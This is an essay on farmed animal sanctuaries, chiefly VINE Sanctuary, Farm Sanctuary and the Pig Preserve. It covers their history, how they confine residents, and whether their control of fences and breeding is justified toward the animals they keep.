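# Farmed animal sanctuaries: how they keep animals after exploitation ends, and whether that keeping is just

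## What a farmed animal sanctuary is

A farmed animal sanctuary takes in cows, pigs, chickens and other animals from agriculture and keeps them for the rest of their lives, without slaughtering or selling them. The animals are called residents. The keepers are the people who run the sanctuary, care for the residents and make decisions for them. Many sanctuaries are charities in farming areas that depend on donations and volunteers.

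A sanctuary keeps animals for a different reason than a farm does, but much of the keeping is the same. Keepers put up fences, arrange sterilisations, give medicine to animals who resist it, and decide which animals share a field. Some supporters of sanctuaries see this as respect for animals who need protection, while others see it as well-meant captivity.

### How animals arrive and how they live

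Few farmed animals leave agriculture alive. *Farm sanctuaries* (Humane World for Animals, 2026) lists the usual ways out. Some animals escape from farms, slaughterhouses or lorries, and animal control officers catch them and pass them on. Farmers occasionally give up animals who are too sick or injured to become food. Courts and humane societies take others from their owners in cruelty cases, though not often, because American cruelty law protects farmed animals far less than pets. These cases can take months. Farm Sanctuary, which started the American movement, fought for months over custody of 180 animals from Cattaraugus County, New York, before it won the right to keep them in 2016. It also went to Ohio in 2000 to help more than 1,500 hens trapped in crushed cages after tornadoes hit an egg farm, and in 2022 it helped a beef farmer who had grown fond of his 60 cows find homes for them.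 Other animals are abandoned. *Animal activists celebrate their first global 'Sanctuary Day'* (Bottar, 2026) describes a quail named Quincy, the only survivor of a flock that someone left in a garage when moving house.

Sanctuaries turn many animals away. Tiny Hooves in Wisconsin has more than 140 residents and no room for more, according to Shepherd Express' *Tiny Hooves Sanctuary Cares for Abused and Neglected Farm Animals*, and it refers new cases to its neighbours when it can. *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015), by the writer Sue Donaldson and the philosopher Will Kymlicka, is the main theoretical work on the subject. Donaldson and Kymlicka found no common rule for choosing which animals to accept. Some sanctuaries take animals from the surrounding area, some specialise in one species, and some take a sample of species so that visitors can meet one of each.

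In *Winging It*, a doctoral dissertation in geography, Rosenfeld (2019) describes one arrival in unusual detail. An anti-cruelty society had uncovered a cockfighting ring in Wisconsin and needed somewhere to put the birds. Sanctuaries take in fighting birds alongside other chickens, although fighting birds are not strictly farm stock. An experienced chicken rescue in Minnesota could not help because moving birds across a state line requires paperwork and medical tests. Heartland Farm Sanctuary, which had never attempted a large rescue, hired a truck and collected 126 birds from small dark cages, some of which also held dead birds.

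Because it was winter, staff and volunteers first quarantined the birds in their own basements and garages, and one worker's studio flat became the infirmary. Many of the birds were too ill to save, and the barn manager mostly remembered the first couple of months for the trips to the vet to have birds euthanised. Most of the survivors then moved to an empty barn, where people wore boot covers and disposable gloves. Twenty-seven of the birds were roosters, which cockfighters breed and train to attack one another on sight, so Heartland introduced them gradually, using a method it had learned from other sanctuaries. Keepers first covered a rooster's crate so that he and the other birds could hear and smell each other without seeing each other. They then uncovered the crate and put treats on both sides of the wire so that the birds ate together. Finally, they opened the crate, waited for a fight,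 put him back and tried again later. When Rosenfeld first let an adult called Jaime out among the adolescents, a fight began within seconds.

A few months later the anti-cruelty society found more birds from the same ring. By then officials had restricted the transport of birds because of the 2015 bird flu epidemic, so Heartland could not collect them and they were euthanized.

An ordinary day is mostly feeding and cleaning. On a first shift at Heartland, which took about four hours, Rosenfeld raked up the droppings of some 100 chickens, scraped perches and windowsills, laid fresh straw, carried birds to outdoor runs, and handed out pellets and donated fruit. At Yesahcan Sanctuary in Florida, which has nearly 100 residents, the founder sets out by golf cart before sunrise to feed them. The goats have a grass field and a barn, the pigs a sandy enclosure, the chickens thick undergrowth around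 a pond, and the cows a mixture of pasture and woodland. The animals rest or forage in the afternoon, eat again and settle for the night. This description comes from Humane World for Animals, which employs the founder and campaigns for farmed animals. That is probably why it leaves out the bad days, but the routine it describes matches Rosenfeld's account.

### From one sheep to several hundred sanctuaries

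In August 1986 two activists, Gene Baur and Lorri Houston, were investigating a stockyard in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, when they saw a sheep lift her head from a pile of carcasses. They took her to a vet, expecting to have to euthanise her, but twenty minutes into treatment she was moving about and eating. They named her Hilda, and she lived with their organisation, Farm Sanctuary, for eleven years. Baur and Houston had chosen the organisation's name before they had any animals. At that point "sanctuary" was symbolic, and their work was exposing conditions on farms and in slaughterhouses.

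Donaldson and Kymlicka correctly date the start of the movement to 1986, but they place it at Watkins Glen, New York, where Farm Sanctuary did not open until 1 January 1990, on 175 acres. Hilda first lived behind Baur's small rowhouse in Delaware, and the organisation then moved to Pennsylvania before Watkins Glen. In those years it raised money partly by selling vegan hot dogs from a van at Grateful Dead concerts. Farm Sanctuary now has more than 400 residents on 275 acres at Watkins Glen and about 100 more on 39 acres in Acton, California.

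According to Rosenfeld, Farm Sanctuary renovated old barns and housed its residents by species, and many later founders did the same, some after attending its workshops or interning there. Rosenfeld's map of American sanctuaries that take chickens shows most openings in the 1990s and the 2010s. The idea also spread to Spain. For *In Spain, sanctuaries give forever homes to rescued farmed animals*, Daly (2021) interviewed a woman who had never heard of an animal sanctuary when she rescued a sick pig nearly fifteen years earlier. By 2021, Spain had a few dozen sanctuaries, one with 1,500 residents.

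Farm Sanctuary calls itself the first farm animal sanctuary in the world, but Indian cow shelters, or gaushalas, have long housed infertile, abandoned and old cows. Gaushalas are a different sort of institution, though. The survey of managers in *The Management of Cow Shelters (Gaushalas) in India* covered milk yields and whether calves born there were sold, donated or reared, questions that would make little sense at Farm Sanctuary's Watkins Glen site.

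Nobody knows exactly how many sanctuaries exist. The United States has no national legal definition of an animal sanctuary, as New Roots Institute's *The Importance of Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* points out, and anyone may use the word. The Open Sanctuary Project, which publishes guidance for keepers, links to half a dozen directories that separate groups compile. In 2015 Donaldson and Kymlicka counted at least 50 American sanctuaries with a public profile. The newest worldwide figure, from Bottar's April 2026 report, is "hundreds", the same as in Farm Sanctuary's *Over 100 Animal Sanctuaries Worldwide to Unite for Sanctuary Day*. Faunalytics' *A Farm Sanctuary Tour's Effects On Intentions And Diet Change* gives "hundreds" for the United States alone. The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries has accredited about 36 organisations that keep farm animals, but this is a minimum because many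 small sanctuaries cannot afford to meet its demanding standards.

The number of residents is even less certain. Humane World for Animals says there are "thousands" around the world, and estimates that people slaughter 97.6 billion land animals for food each year, a figure that excludes fish. If there are 10,000 residents, that is one for every 9.8 million animals killed in a year. If there are 100,000, which several hundred sanctuaries with one or two hundred residents each might just reach, that is one for every 976,000. People slaughter 100,000 land animals roughly every half a minute. These ratios overstate the share of animals that reach sanctuaries, because they compare residents who arrived over many years with the deaths of a single year. If residents stay five years on average, a population of 100,000 means 20,000 arrivals a year, or one for about every 4.9 million animals killed.

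### Six commitments and the model built on them

A rescue effort on this scale cannot empty the farms, and sanctuaries do not claim that it will. Donaldson and Kymlicka read sanctuaries' mission statements and visited several in their region to find out what they do aim at. They found no binding code, but they did find six commitments that recur:

1. A duty of care: give animals whom people have abused a safe place to heal, and put their needs first.
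2. Species-typical flourishing: let residents do what is natural for their kind.
3. Individuality: treat each resident as a personality with her own needs, desires and relationships.
4. Non-exploitation: do not use residents commercially or sell them, and dispute the idea that domesticated animals exist to serve people.
5. Non-perpetuation: prevent breeding, so as not to prolong animal farming, and spend the money on animals who already exist.
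6. Awareness and advocacy: teach the public what farmed animals can feel and what farming does to them.

Some of these six commitments are in tension. Mating and raising young are among the most typical behaviours of a species, so the fifth commitment restricts part of what the second allows. The sixth requires the residents to be on view, even though under the fourth they are not there for human purposes.

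Donaldson and Kymlicka call the institution that grows out of these commitments the refuge and advocacy model. It typically looks like a family farm in a children's book, with red barns, fenced pastures and a separate enclosure for each species. A founding family does the work at first, then recruits volunteers, registers as a charity and acquires a board. Visitors tour the place, learn how modern farms operate, and meet resident animals presented as "ambassadors" for those still on farms. The guides hope visitors will change their diet and donate. Donaldson and Kymlicka use the model as a tool of analysis and state that no actual sanctuary fits it exactly. The intentional community model is at the other end of their scale, and its residents are members who help shape how the place works. The sanctuaries they visited fell between the two.

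VINE Sanctuary in Vermont is their most frequent example of a place that leans towards the second model. Its name stands for "Veganism is the Next Evolution". Miriam Jones and pattrice jones, who writes her name in lower case, founded it in 2000 as a refuge for chickens from the poultry industry. It was the first sanctuary to work out how to rehabilitate fighting roosters, and Heartland's method for Jaime came partly from there. VINE is now in dairy country and takes in dairy cows in particular. Cows and chickens mingle on rough, partly wooded ground, whereas a standard sanctuary would give each species its own field. The usual objection to mixing them is that large animals trample small ones and chicken feed makes cows ill. To prevent this, VINE has built shelters and feeding stations that chickens can enter and larger animals cannot.

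### Farm, zoo, shelter, reserve

A sanctuary can look much like a farm to a visitor, and Donaldson and Kymlicka worry that day trippers may experience it as a kind of zoo. The answers to four questions distinguish it from similar institutions. Those given below are typical, but particular institutions depart from them.

| | Who benefits? | Who may be killed? | Who may breed? | Who may leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
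| Farm | Owner and customers | Any animal, when it pays | Animals the farmer selects | None, except by sale |
| Zoo | Visitors; in principle, the species | Surplus or ailing animals, at some zoos | Animals in a breeding programme | Those the zoo transfers |
| Temporary shelter | The animal and the adopter | Very ill animals; at some shelters, unwanted ones | None, as a rule | Most, by adoption |
| Wildlife reserve | Wild populations and their habitat | Prey; also animals that managers cull | All | Any that can cross the boundary |
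| Farmed animal sanctuary | The resident | A resident whose suffering keepers judge beyond relief | None, as a rule | None at will; some by adoption |

The sanctuary's row is more complicated in practice. Euthanasia was part of the work from the beginning. Rosenfeld notes that before Farm Sanctuary had room for many animals, much of its direct help consisted of getting a vet to euthanise cows too weak to stand. The Global Federation's criteria, as Sentient Media summarises them, exclude any place that breeds or trades animals, but births still happen. Three sheep from a cruelty case in North Carolina were already pregnant when they reached Watkins Glen, and Farm Sanctuary (2024) announced the birth of four lambs. Animals promised a home for life may also move. Farm Sanctuary has placed many animals with private adopters through its own network, and Jaime the rooster went to live with a former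 Heartland volunteer who keeps a few cows and chickens.

A sanctuary differs greatly from a farm in the first three columns, but not in the fourth. A cow at the Watkins Glen sanctuary, like a cow at a nearby dairy, cannot leave on her own and moves elsewhere only when a person arranges it.

### Custody and paternalism

Custody is having charge of someone: holding them, answering for their safety, and making decisions that they would otherwise make or that nobody would make at all. Parents have custody of a child and a prison has custody of its inmates, so custody may or may not be kind, and it may serve the one held or someone else. When a farmer's herd goes to a sanctuary, custody passes to the sanctuary's keepers and its purpose changes. Post-exploitative custody means keeping and controlling beings for their own sake after people have used them for profit. It normally involves captivity,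 since the residents are confined and rely on those who control them for food and shelter.

Paternalism is narrower, because it means overriding someone's will for that individual's own good. A keeper who holds a struggling hen to give her an antibiotic acts paternalistically. A keeper who shuts the goats in so that a school party can cross the yard also overrides their will, but this is not paternalism because it is done for the visitors' convenience. Sterilising a ram is harder to classify. He may benefit, for example by getting into fewer fights, but the main beneficiaries could well be animals still on farms, who get the space and money that his lambs would have taken up. The defence of giving the antibiotic appeals only to the hen's own good, so it is not enough to justify sterilising the ram.

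## Confinement, and why residents cannot simply be released

A keeper confines a ram or a hen every day, but sterilises the ram only once and gives the hen antibiotics only when she is ill. Much of the other care depends on confinement, because nobody can treat or count an animal who has wandered off. Confinement also raises the question of why sanctuaries don't release residents who no longer have to make money for anyone. The answer depends heavily on the resident, and so does the sense in which he or she is a captive at all.

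### Four residents and one definition

In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity*, the philosopher Lori Gruen defines a captive as a normally functioning adult whom others confine and control, and who relies on them for her basic needs. Gruen restricts the definition to such adults because people do not generally think of dependent children, or of adults with severe cognitive disabilities, as captives. They could not look after themselves, and those who limit their freedom do so ostensibly for their good. She is much less willing to say this of healthy adult animals. She writes that whether captivity is good for them, as some people assume, depends on the animal and the place, and that elephants and marine mammals cannot thrive in it.

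Sanctuary residents fit this definition to different degrees, and a healthy cow in a large wooded pasture fits it best. VINE, a sanctuary in Vermont, keeps most of its cows on a hillside above the other residents. Shen (2022), a landscape architecture student who lived at VINE for about three weeks, mapped the hillside in *Tending Sanctuary*. The largest herd had 29 cows on 32 acres, half of it forest. The cows slept outdoors, and people came mainly to count them, check their health and drop off hay. Even so, such a cow meets every part of the definition. She is a capable adult, she lives inside a fence, keepers decide which herd she belongs to, and she eats the hay they bring.

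VINE's co-founder pattrice jones told Shen that with even more room the cows could forage for themselves and would need no hay in summer. People often give a domesticated animal's dependence as the reason for confining her, but in summer, though not in a Vermont winter, the cows at VINE depend on people for feed because they are confined.

A hen who cannot survive predators is a harder case. She may be healthy, and she can find food, dust-bathe and fly up to a perch, but she might not last a week in a wood with foxes. At the end of her essay, Gruen describes captives as beings who are otherwise quite capable of living freely, which seems to exclude this hen. Yet in the same passage Gruen counts wild animals bred in captivity as captives, though they would die if released. The two remarks are consistent only if normal functioning doesn't require the ability to survive release. A sensible reading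 is that an adult functions normally if she can do for herself what others of her kind can do in surroundings that suit them. By that standard the hen is a captive, though her keepers have a good reason to keep her captive.

*Animal Agency in Community* (Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, 2020), a field study of the VINE sanctuary, found that a few residents, including Muscovy ducks, leave and come back as they please. Because these ducks can fly away, they are not confined and so are not captives, even if they eat at VINE every day and even though a keeper could clip their wings. Some of VINE's pigeons and doves are kept in aviaries because they cannot live wild, for reasons particular to each bird, and the sanctuary's coordinator says that they clearly chafe at it. These birds are captives, although the same keepers look after them and the ducks with the same intentions.

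The restriction to normal functioning makes it hard to classify animals disabled by breeding. Donaldson and Kymlicka explain that breeders have selected many farmed animals to put on flesh so fast that their hearts and lungs cannot support their weight if they live to maturity. A bird like this may never walk as far as the fence, which is normal for her strain but not for chickens in general. If the comparison is with chickens in general, Gruen's definition excludes her, as it does small children, and she oddly no longer counts as a captive because of the damage the industry did to her body. It seems better to drop the restriction for sanctuaries and call any resident a captive if keepers confine and control her and she relies on them for basic needs. The word then describes her situation and leaves open whether her keepers wrong her.

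### Body, predators and law

Sanctuaries for wild animals also have to justify keeping their residents. Doyle's *Captive Wildlife Sanctuaries* explains why tigers, elephants and other animals from zoos, circuses and private owners are not released. Most have lived in captivity since birth and lack the skills to survive in the wild. They are used to people, which could get them killed, and many are old or ill. Doyle works for an organisation that runs three such sanctuaries, one of them on 2,300 acres, but she still calls lifelong captivity morally problematic.

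Elephants at least have a natural range where other elephants live, but cattle do not. The last known aurochs, their wild ancestors, lived in a Polish forest in the early seventeenth century. A cow released in Vermont or New York would be on land that somebody owns.

A resident's own body may be the first obstacle to release. Milkshake, a Holstein who came to VINE from a nearby cruelty case at about nine months old, is one of the tallest animals there. He can browse leaves that the other cows cannot reach, but dairy breeding has also left him prone to hip injuries and an early death. Changing the law or the landscape would not fix that. Sometimes, though, the body improves. Some cows who arrived at VINE with swollen udders and legs that could barely support them now manage steep, wooded ground after carefully graded exercise. An animal who could not have survived release at first may be much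 better equipped for it a year or two later.

Predators and terrain can also rule out release, even for a healthy animal, though domesticated birds vary widely in how well they can cope. Donaldson and Kymlicka describe three turkeys at a private sanctuary outside Kingston, Ontario. They were Narragansetts, a heritage breed much hardier than the turkeys of industrial farms, and they could fly over the fences. Wild turkeys often visited. At first the three stayed, and the keepers removed their eggs under the sanctuary's no-breeding policy. Then the two females began to come and go. One of them nested outside, returned with a chick, stayed for a while, and then left with the chick and the other female to join the wild flock. The male remained and took up with two mallards. Nobody knows what became of the others, and Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that they would have been safer at the sanctuary.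 But the females had some months' experience of both places before they left, which they would not have had if a keeper had simply driven them out one morning.

The law is often the main obstacle to releasing a healthy cow. Blattner and colleagues point to rules on private property, zoning, public order and animal control. A resident who strays risks being impounded, quarantined or killed. Ebony, an Angus cross in VINE's herd, escaped slaughter while pregnant and fled to the forests of upstate New York, where people saw her roaming with another adult cow in 2019. She gave birth there, and according to Shen her calf Ivory had no contact with people for his first six months. Ebony eventually found refuge at a hobby farm, then moved to Farm Sanctuary and later VINE. A neighbour shot the other cow. This single, second-hand story does not show that the two could have lived in the forest for years,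 but the only death it reports is the shooting.

Zoning affects where sanctuaries can operate. Donaldson and Kymlicka think it is one reason so many are in farming districts, where the rules already allow people to keep cows. Even there, the zoning categories don't fit sanctuaries well. Officials classed Woodstock Sanctuary in New York State as a residence with an agricultural use, but others contested this, and the town assessor remarked that there was no code for a sanctuary.

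Blattner and colleagues suggest that much of this could change if the people next door treated a wandering resident as a neighbour or a visitor, and if land were held in common. Animals and outsiders could then negotiate a sanctuary's boundaries together. This is plausible for Ebony, but it would help a hen less because foxes would still prey on her. People would also still have some reason to object to loose cattle, since a herd would do the same damage to a vegetable field on common land. But some of the danger from which sanctuaries protect their residents does come from other people, who could behave differently.

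### Fences, coops and cleared ground

The perimeter fence is the most basic means of confinement, and keepers usually justify it by safety. At VINE, an electric fence generally keeps bears away from residents, and keeps residents away from roads, guns and other people's land. Shen's map shows that the fence is well inside the property line. Residents can use about 50 of VINE's roughly 115 acres, and the other 65 are a preserve where wild animals take refuge in the hunting season. According to jones, the cows would happily explore beyond their present limits. Their own safety and the neighbours' rights cannot fully explain a boundary inside VINE's own land, which probably benefits the deer most.

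A few residents get past the fences. A cow called Faith has slipped between the cables more than once. When Shen saw her do it, Faith was eating ferns on the far side and showed no sign of leaving her herd, but staff coaxed her back. A hen called Gaia, whom the authorities had seized with some 900 others from a bird-fighting operation, regularly runs under a fence into the forest. When Shen raised the alarm, a staff member explained that Gaia always came home. Staff let the hen roam but not the cow, even though a hen is in far more danger from predators. The most likely explanation is that a cow at large can end up on a road or in a pound, whereas hardly anyone minds a stray hen.

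Many birds do not test the boundary. Shen followed two roosters over three short sessions and found that neither went more than fifty feet from his coop, although both could have. A fence may confine such a bird without keeping him from anything he wants to do, at least while his wants stay the same.

Internal fences also divide VINE's land into four areas. Shen reports that the fences are for safety, health monitoring and head counts. One low-voltage fence on the hill is used only in winter, to close off upper pastures while they are dangerously icy, so it restricts the cows no more than the danger requires.

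Night housing is mainly for birds and smaller animals. In the evening, VINE's staff put most of the birds into coops and enclose some of the sheep and goats, while the hill cows stay out. Two dogs guard the birds in the lower area by day. Staff open the coops at six on summer mornings, and in winter they work from eight until four. How long the birds are shut in therefore depends on staff shifts as well as daylight, though in a northern winter the two roughly coincide. Being shut in makes little difference to a hen who would be asleep on a perch anyway, but it matters more if she wants to sleep somewhere else. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that chickens with access to woods can relearn how to roost in trees, and keepers cannot always coax them down.

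Keepers give more reasons for separating animals by species or sex. Besides trampling and unsuitable feed, they cite diseases that pass between species, the different ground each species needs, and fights between males. They also say that animals prefer their own kind. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that nobody can know this at a sanctuary that has never let them mix, and that friendships across species are common where residents have the chance. At VINE, a sheep called Broggy is strongly attached to the cows, and a pig called Valkyrie sleeps beside an alpaca. Separation by sex is sometimes much harder to avoid. Because diners like thin skin, breeders have produced turkeys whose skin is so thin that a male who mounts a female shreds her back. Keepers have to separate these birds or watch them very closely.

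Finally, some sanctuaries remove toxic plants from their land because they fear that horses will eat red oak or that goats will eat choke cherry. So many plants are harmful to each species that removing them all leaves very little growing. Donaldson and Kymlicka consider this excessive. They argue that animals rarely eat poisonous plants unless they are starving, because they try tiny amounts of anything unfamiliar and learn from older animals what to avoid. They recommend that keepers supply plenty of good food, watch for signs of poisoning and remove only the most dangerous species. This is reasonable, but it is based on how animals generally behave, not on a count of poisonings at sanctuaries. A goat who has spent her life in a shed has had no older goat to learn from, so her first months on rough ground could be riskier than Donaldson and Kymlicka suggest.

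Clearing land also lets keepers see across it. VINE cut about 20 acres of trees to make pasture, and the clearings make it easier to find the cows and check on them. Its co-founder Miriam Jones has come to regret some of the felling after seeing how much the cows love the forest.

### The Pig Preserve and VINE's gate

The Pig Preserve in Tennessee gives its pigs more space and controls them less than most sanctuaries do. About 100 farm pigs, potbellied pigs, feral pigs and crosses live together on 100 acres of mixed natural landscape. Many other sanctuaries would keep these kinds of pigs apart to prevent injuries. The pigs form their own groups and largely decide how much contact they have with people. Keepers still monitor them closely, call the vet, and feed them when forage runs short. Old or ailing pigs live in a more conventional enclosure.

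The Preserve has accepted many pigs whom other sanctuaries had labelled "problem" pigs because they were hard to handle or attacked other animals. It reports that once they have space and freedom, much of this behaviour "disappears rather quickly". Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that crowding and control had caused the behaviour, rather than anything in the pigs themselves. If they are right, some of the fences between pigs help cause the fighting that keepers built them to prevent, much as the fence around VINE's cows helps create their need for hay.

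The evidence for this is thin, however. It comes from the Preserve's own website, and a sanctuary that depends on donations has reason to present its results favourably. The pigs also changed companions and keepers when they moved, so space was not the only difference. The Preserve favours younger and healthier pigs because they have the most to gain from the terrain, so its results may not hold for old or lame ones. A fairer comparison would follow similar "problem" pigs moved to roomy and cramped sanctuaries and count their fights. The claim is still plausible, because a pig with plenty of space can walk away from a fight.

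Giving residents more space can also put them in danger. Coyotes and bears visit the Preserve. On any large, rough site, residents can avoid their health checks, and a cow who falls in the hills may lie there for hours before anyone finds her. More space per animal also means fewer places. A sanctuary that allows an acre for each pig fills up sooner than one with small paddocks and has to turn more animals away. Donaldson and Kymlicka acknowledge this tension but lean towards giving each animal room, because a very safe life can still be a poor one, though a pig still waiting for a place might be better off if sanctuaries chose to house more animals.

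VINE has a more modest barrier, a gate between the hill pasture and the Commons, the area around the main barn where many species live together. The gate keeps out a few hill cows who are too large or boisterous for a crowded yard and might injure small or frail cows by mounting them. Many of the others may cross. According to Blattner and colleagues, a cow who wants to change sides stands at the gate until someone opens it. Some cows do this often and some never do. The keepers usually encourage frail cows to live in the Commons, where the ground is gentler, but when one cow in poor health repeatedly made it clear that she wanted to be with the hill herd, they let her go.

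The gate makes the fence much less of an imposition on a cow who can use it, but she can only choose between two enclosures and cannot leave both. She also needs a person nearby who notices her and understands what she wants. Shen, who visited four years after Blattner and colleagues did their fieldwork, describes cows standing at gates because it was nearly time for food. A keeper has to know a cow well to tell whether she is waiting for food or wants the company on the other side.

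### Whom the fence serves

Baldy, a rooster at VINE, tries hard to stay out of his coop at night. The keepers shut him in anyway because he is not wary enough of predators. This is paternalism in the strict sense, since what he wants is clear. The case for shutting him in is fairly strong, because he would probably die if he misjudged the danger, while needless confinement would only deprive him of a night outdoors. The keepers also let him out every morning. Their case would be weaker if a milder measure, such as a predator-proof open-air roost, would keep him almost as safe.

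Baldy's coop also suits the keepers. VINE used to do its daily health check by approaching birds in the open, but the birds' reactions persuaded staff to handle them as they come out of the coop instead. A barrier that makes the keepers' work easier can still be justified, and a useful test is whether they would still want it if they had unlimited time and help. Baldy would still need his coop because of predators, and the hill cows would still need the winter fence. A fence meant only to make counting quicker would be unnecessary. VINE's carer Kevin Cudabac spends hours on safety counts that a smaller range would spare him, but VINE has kept the larger range because the cows plainly prefer it.

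Keepers have limited time and help, and an hour spent searching the woods for one cow is an hour not spent caring for a sick one. Convenience can therefore be a good reason for a fence, but the fence serves the keepers rather than the residents unless keepers spend the time it saves on the residents and move it outwards when more people can do the work.

VINE's gate keeps a boisterous cow away from the frail cows in the yard. It doesn't benefit him, and it saves the keepers little work, since they have to keep opening it for others. Protecting the frail cows can be a good enough reason to confine him, but because the benefit is theirs, the keepers still owe him a decent life on his side of the gate. At VINE, that means a hillside, a forest and a herd. Of the usual barriers, a separate field for every species is the hardest to defend. Unless disease or a vulnerability such as a turkey's thin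 skin requires separation, shelters and feeders like VINE's can provide much of the same protection, though they require some carpentry and much more supervision.

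## Control of breeding

Donaldson and Kymlicka found that almost all farmed animal sanctuaries have a no-breeding policy, meaning that they prevent residents from reproducing, and that people in the movement almost universally consider this necessary for a sanctuary to be ethical. It is also one of the most intrusive things sanctuaries do. Keepers sometimes enforce the policy by fencing a ram away from the ewes, which they can later undo, whereas castration permanently ends his fertility.

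### Castration, separation and egg collection

Keepers prevent breeding among cattle, sheep, goats and pigs mainly by neutering the males. The Open Sanctuary Project's *Why Residents Shouldn’t Breed At A Farmed Animal Sanctuary* advises neutering every male mammal on arrival, or as soon as a vet considers him mature and healthy enough. Castration is usually a much smaller operation than spaying, because the testicles lie outside the abdomen, whereas the vet has to open the abdomen to remove the ovaries. Neutering males also takes fewer operations, since castrating the only bull among ten cows prevents as many calves as spaying all ten. Males often arrive already castrated, because farmers castrate most of those they do not want for breeding. Blattner and colleagues found that most male animals reach VINE partly or fully neutered.

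The Open Sanctuary Project suggests that keepers consider spaying females too, and calls the operation critical to the health of pigs in particular. Very occasionally a vet advises against operating on a male, who must then live with other companions, apart from the fertile females of his species. He avoids the operation but still wants to mate. The philosopher Palmer (2013) makes a similar point about cats in *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?*, arguing that a sterilised cat probably does not want or miss sex, whereas an unsterilised cat kept from mates may be frustrated.

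Sterilising chickens, ducks and turkeys is so risky that the Open Sanctuary Project advises against doing it as a precaution. Keepers instead collect the eggs every day, long before a chick can develop, and can replace them with dummies so that a broody bird has something to sit on. Hens and roosters can then live together and mate freely. Some keepers give hens hormone implants, but these wear off, so someone still has to look for eggs.

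Eggs are easier to find if the birds cannot go far. The Open Sanctuary Project recommends a secure yard or pasture partly for this reason, and warns that a hen who can roam the whole property may disappear and return with chicks. So although this method leaves the hen's body alone, it gives her keepers another reason to fence her in. Separating male and female industrial turkeys to protect the females' skin also prevents fertile eggs.

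Some residents are pregnant when they arrive, as the three sheep at Watkins Glen were. The Open Sanctuary Project advises keepers to test new females for pregnancy. If the pregnancy is early, some sanctuaries induce a miscarriage with the drug Lutalyse, although sheep respond to it less well than other species. Late in the pregnancy, the vet monitors the mother and she gives birth.

The methods differ in how far they intrude on the body, and also in what they take out of a resident's life.

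| Method | Mainly for | Intrusion on the body | Mating | Own young | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castration | Male cattle, sheep, goats and pigs | Surgery | Most of the urge goes | Never | No |
| Spaying | Sows, some other females | Deeper surgery | Most of the urge goes | Never | No |
| Separation by sex | Males whom a vet cannot safely castrate; thin-skinned turkeys | None | Only with their own sex | None while it lasts | Yes |
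| Egg collection | Hens, ducks, turkeys | None | Continues | None while it lasts | Yes |
| Dummy eggs | Broody birds | None | Continues | A nest to sit on, but no chicks | Yes |
| Induced miscarriage | Females in early pregnancy | A drug, then a miscarriage | Unaffected afterwards | Ends this pregnancy | No |

### Births and places

Keepers usually defend the policy with the displacement argument, that a birth takes a place from an animal who already needs one. United Poultry Concerns explains in its *Intake Policy* that hens at its Virginia sanctuary may not hatch their eggs because chicks would leave less room for birds who are already alive. Places are scarce. VINE's co-founder pattrice jones wrote in *Feminist Protectors of Roosters* (2026) that sanctuaries are "always overwhelmed by rooster requests", and several towns in Vermont and New Hampshire have recently worsened the shortage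 by banning roosters. A hen who hatches ten chicks will on average add five more roosters.

Unlimited breeding would soon fill a sanctuary. Suppose that ten cows live with one fertile bull, no animal dies, and each cow has 0.8 calves a year, a round figure assumed for illustration. Eight calves are born in each of the first two years, so the 11 animals become 27. If half the calves are female and have their first calves at two, there are about 38 animals after three years and 53 after four. By then the bull is also mating with his daughters, and Donaldson and Kymlicka give inbreeding as another reason to control reproduction in a small, closed herd.

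No sanctuary proposes to let this happen. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that uncontrolled growth would benefit nobody, but point out that a sanctuary can allow some births without allowing all of them. Even a few births, however, leave less room for rescues. If a sanctuary with 100 places permits one birth a year, and each animal born there lives for 20 years (again, a figure used only for illustration), it will have 20 home-born residents after 20 years. From then on, each death makes room for the next birth, so those 20 places, a fifth of the total, are never free for a rescue.

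Breeding displaces even more rescues if rescued animals arrive partway through their lives. If they stay five years on average, twenty places could take in four a year, so allowing one birth a year means giving up four rescues a year. The calf's 20 years equal the four animals' combined years at the sanctuary, but those four already exist and will probably be killed without a place.

These figures support keeping births rare, but they do not show that sanctuaries should prevent them all. One birth every five years would fill four places instead of 20. Sanctuaries also give up rescues to benefit their residents in other ways, such as by allowing each pig an acre, as the Pig Preserve does. A keeper who accepts fewer rescues so that pigs can roam needs a further reason for never doing so to let a cow raise a calf. One possible reason is that extra land benefits every pig on it, while a birth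 mainly benefits the parent and adds another animal who needs care.

The displacement argument also depends on the number of places being fixed. A sanctuary might reply that lambs attract visitors, whose donations would pay for more places. But that incentive is a good reason to distrust keepers' discretion over breeding. According to the Open Sanctuary Project, many visitors hope or even expect to meet newborns, and breeding animals for them would perpetuate the idea that animals exist for people's entertainment. A firm rule protects a sanctuary that is short of money from the temptation to breed animals for donations. This concern applies to births that keepers plan, and much less to a hen who slips away and hatches eggs by herself.

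### Risky pregnancies and inherited bodies

Another argument for the policy is that pregnancy is dangerous for many residents. Farms impregnate cows and sows repeatedly, and Donaldson and Kymlicka describe the chronic injury, disease and exhaustion that result. The Open Sanctuary Project adds that any pregnancy carries risks, which earlier forced pregnancies can increase. Preventing a worn-out dairy cow from conceiving when she wants to mate is paternalistic in the strict sense, but the keeper has good reason to do it.

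This argument is harder to apply to males. Pregnancy puts the cow's health at risk, but sanctuaries usually prevent it by castrating the bull, who doesn't face that risk. Castrating him is paternalism only if it also benefits him.

Neutering may sometimes benefit the animal. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite Julie Ann Smith's observation that unneutered rabbits are so busy marking, competing, mating and giving birth that they have no chance to do much else. Neutered rabbits get on more peacefully and show other sides of their characters. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that some animals may gain as much in affection and company as they lose in sexual pleasure.

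Palmer's review of the evidence on cats gives reason not to assume that sterilisation benefits every animal's health. Spaying lowers a female's risk of mammary tumours, and neutering makes males fight and roam less. But sterilisation also makes obesity considerably more likely in both sexes, and obesity brings a higher risk of diabetes. Palmer concludes that routine sterilisation is not clearly in cats' own interests, although it may be for an individual cat. Cattle and goats could benefit more or less than cats do, so a keeper who justifies sterilisation by the resident's own health should have evidence about that species and preferably about that animal.

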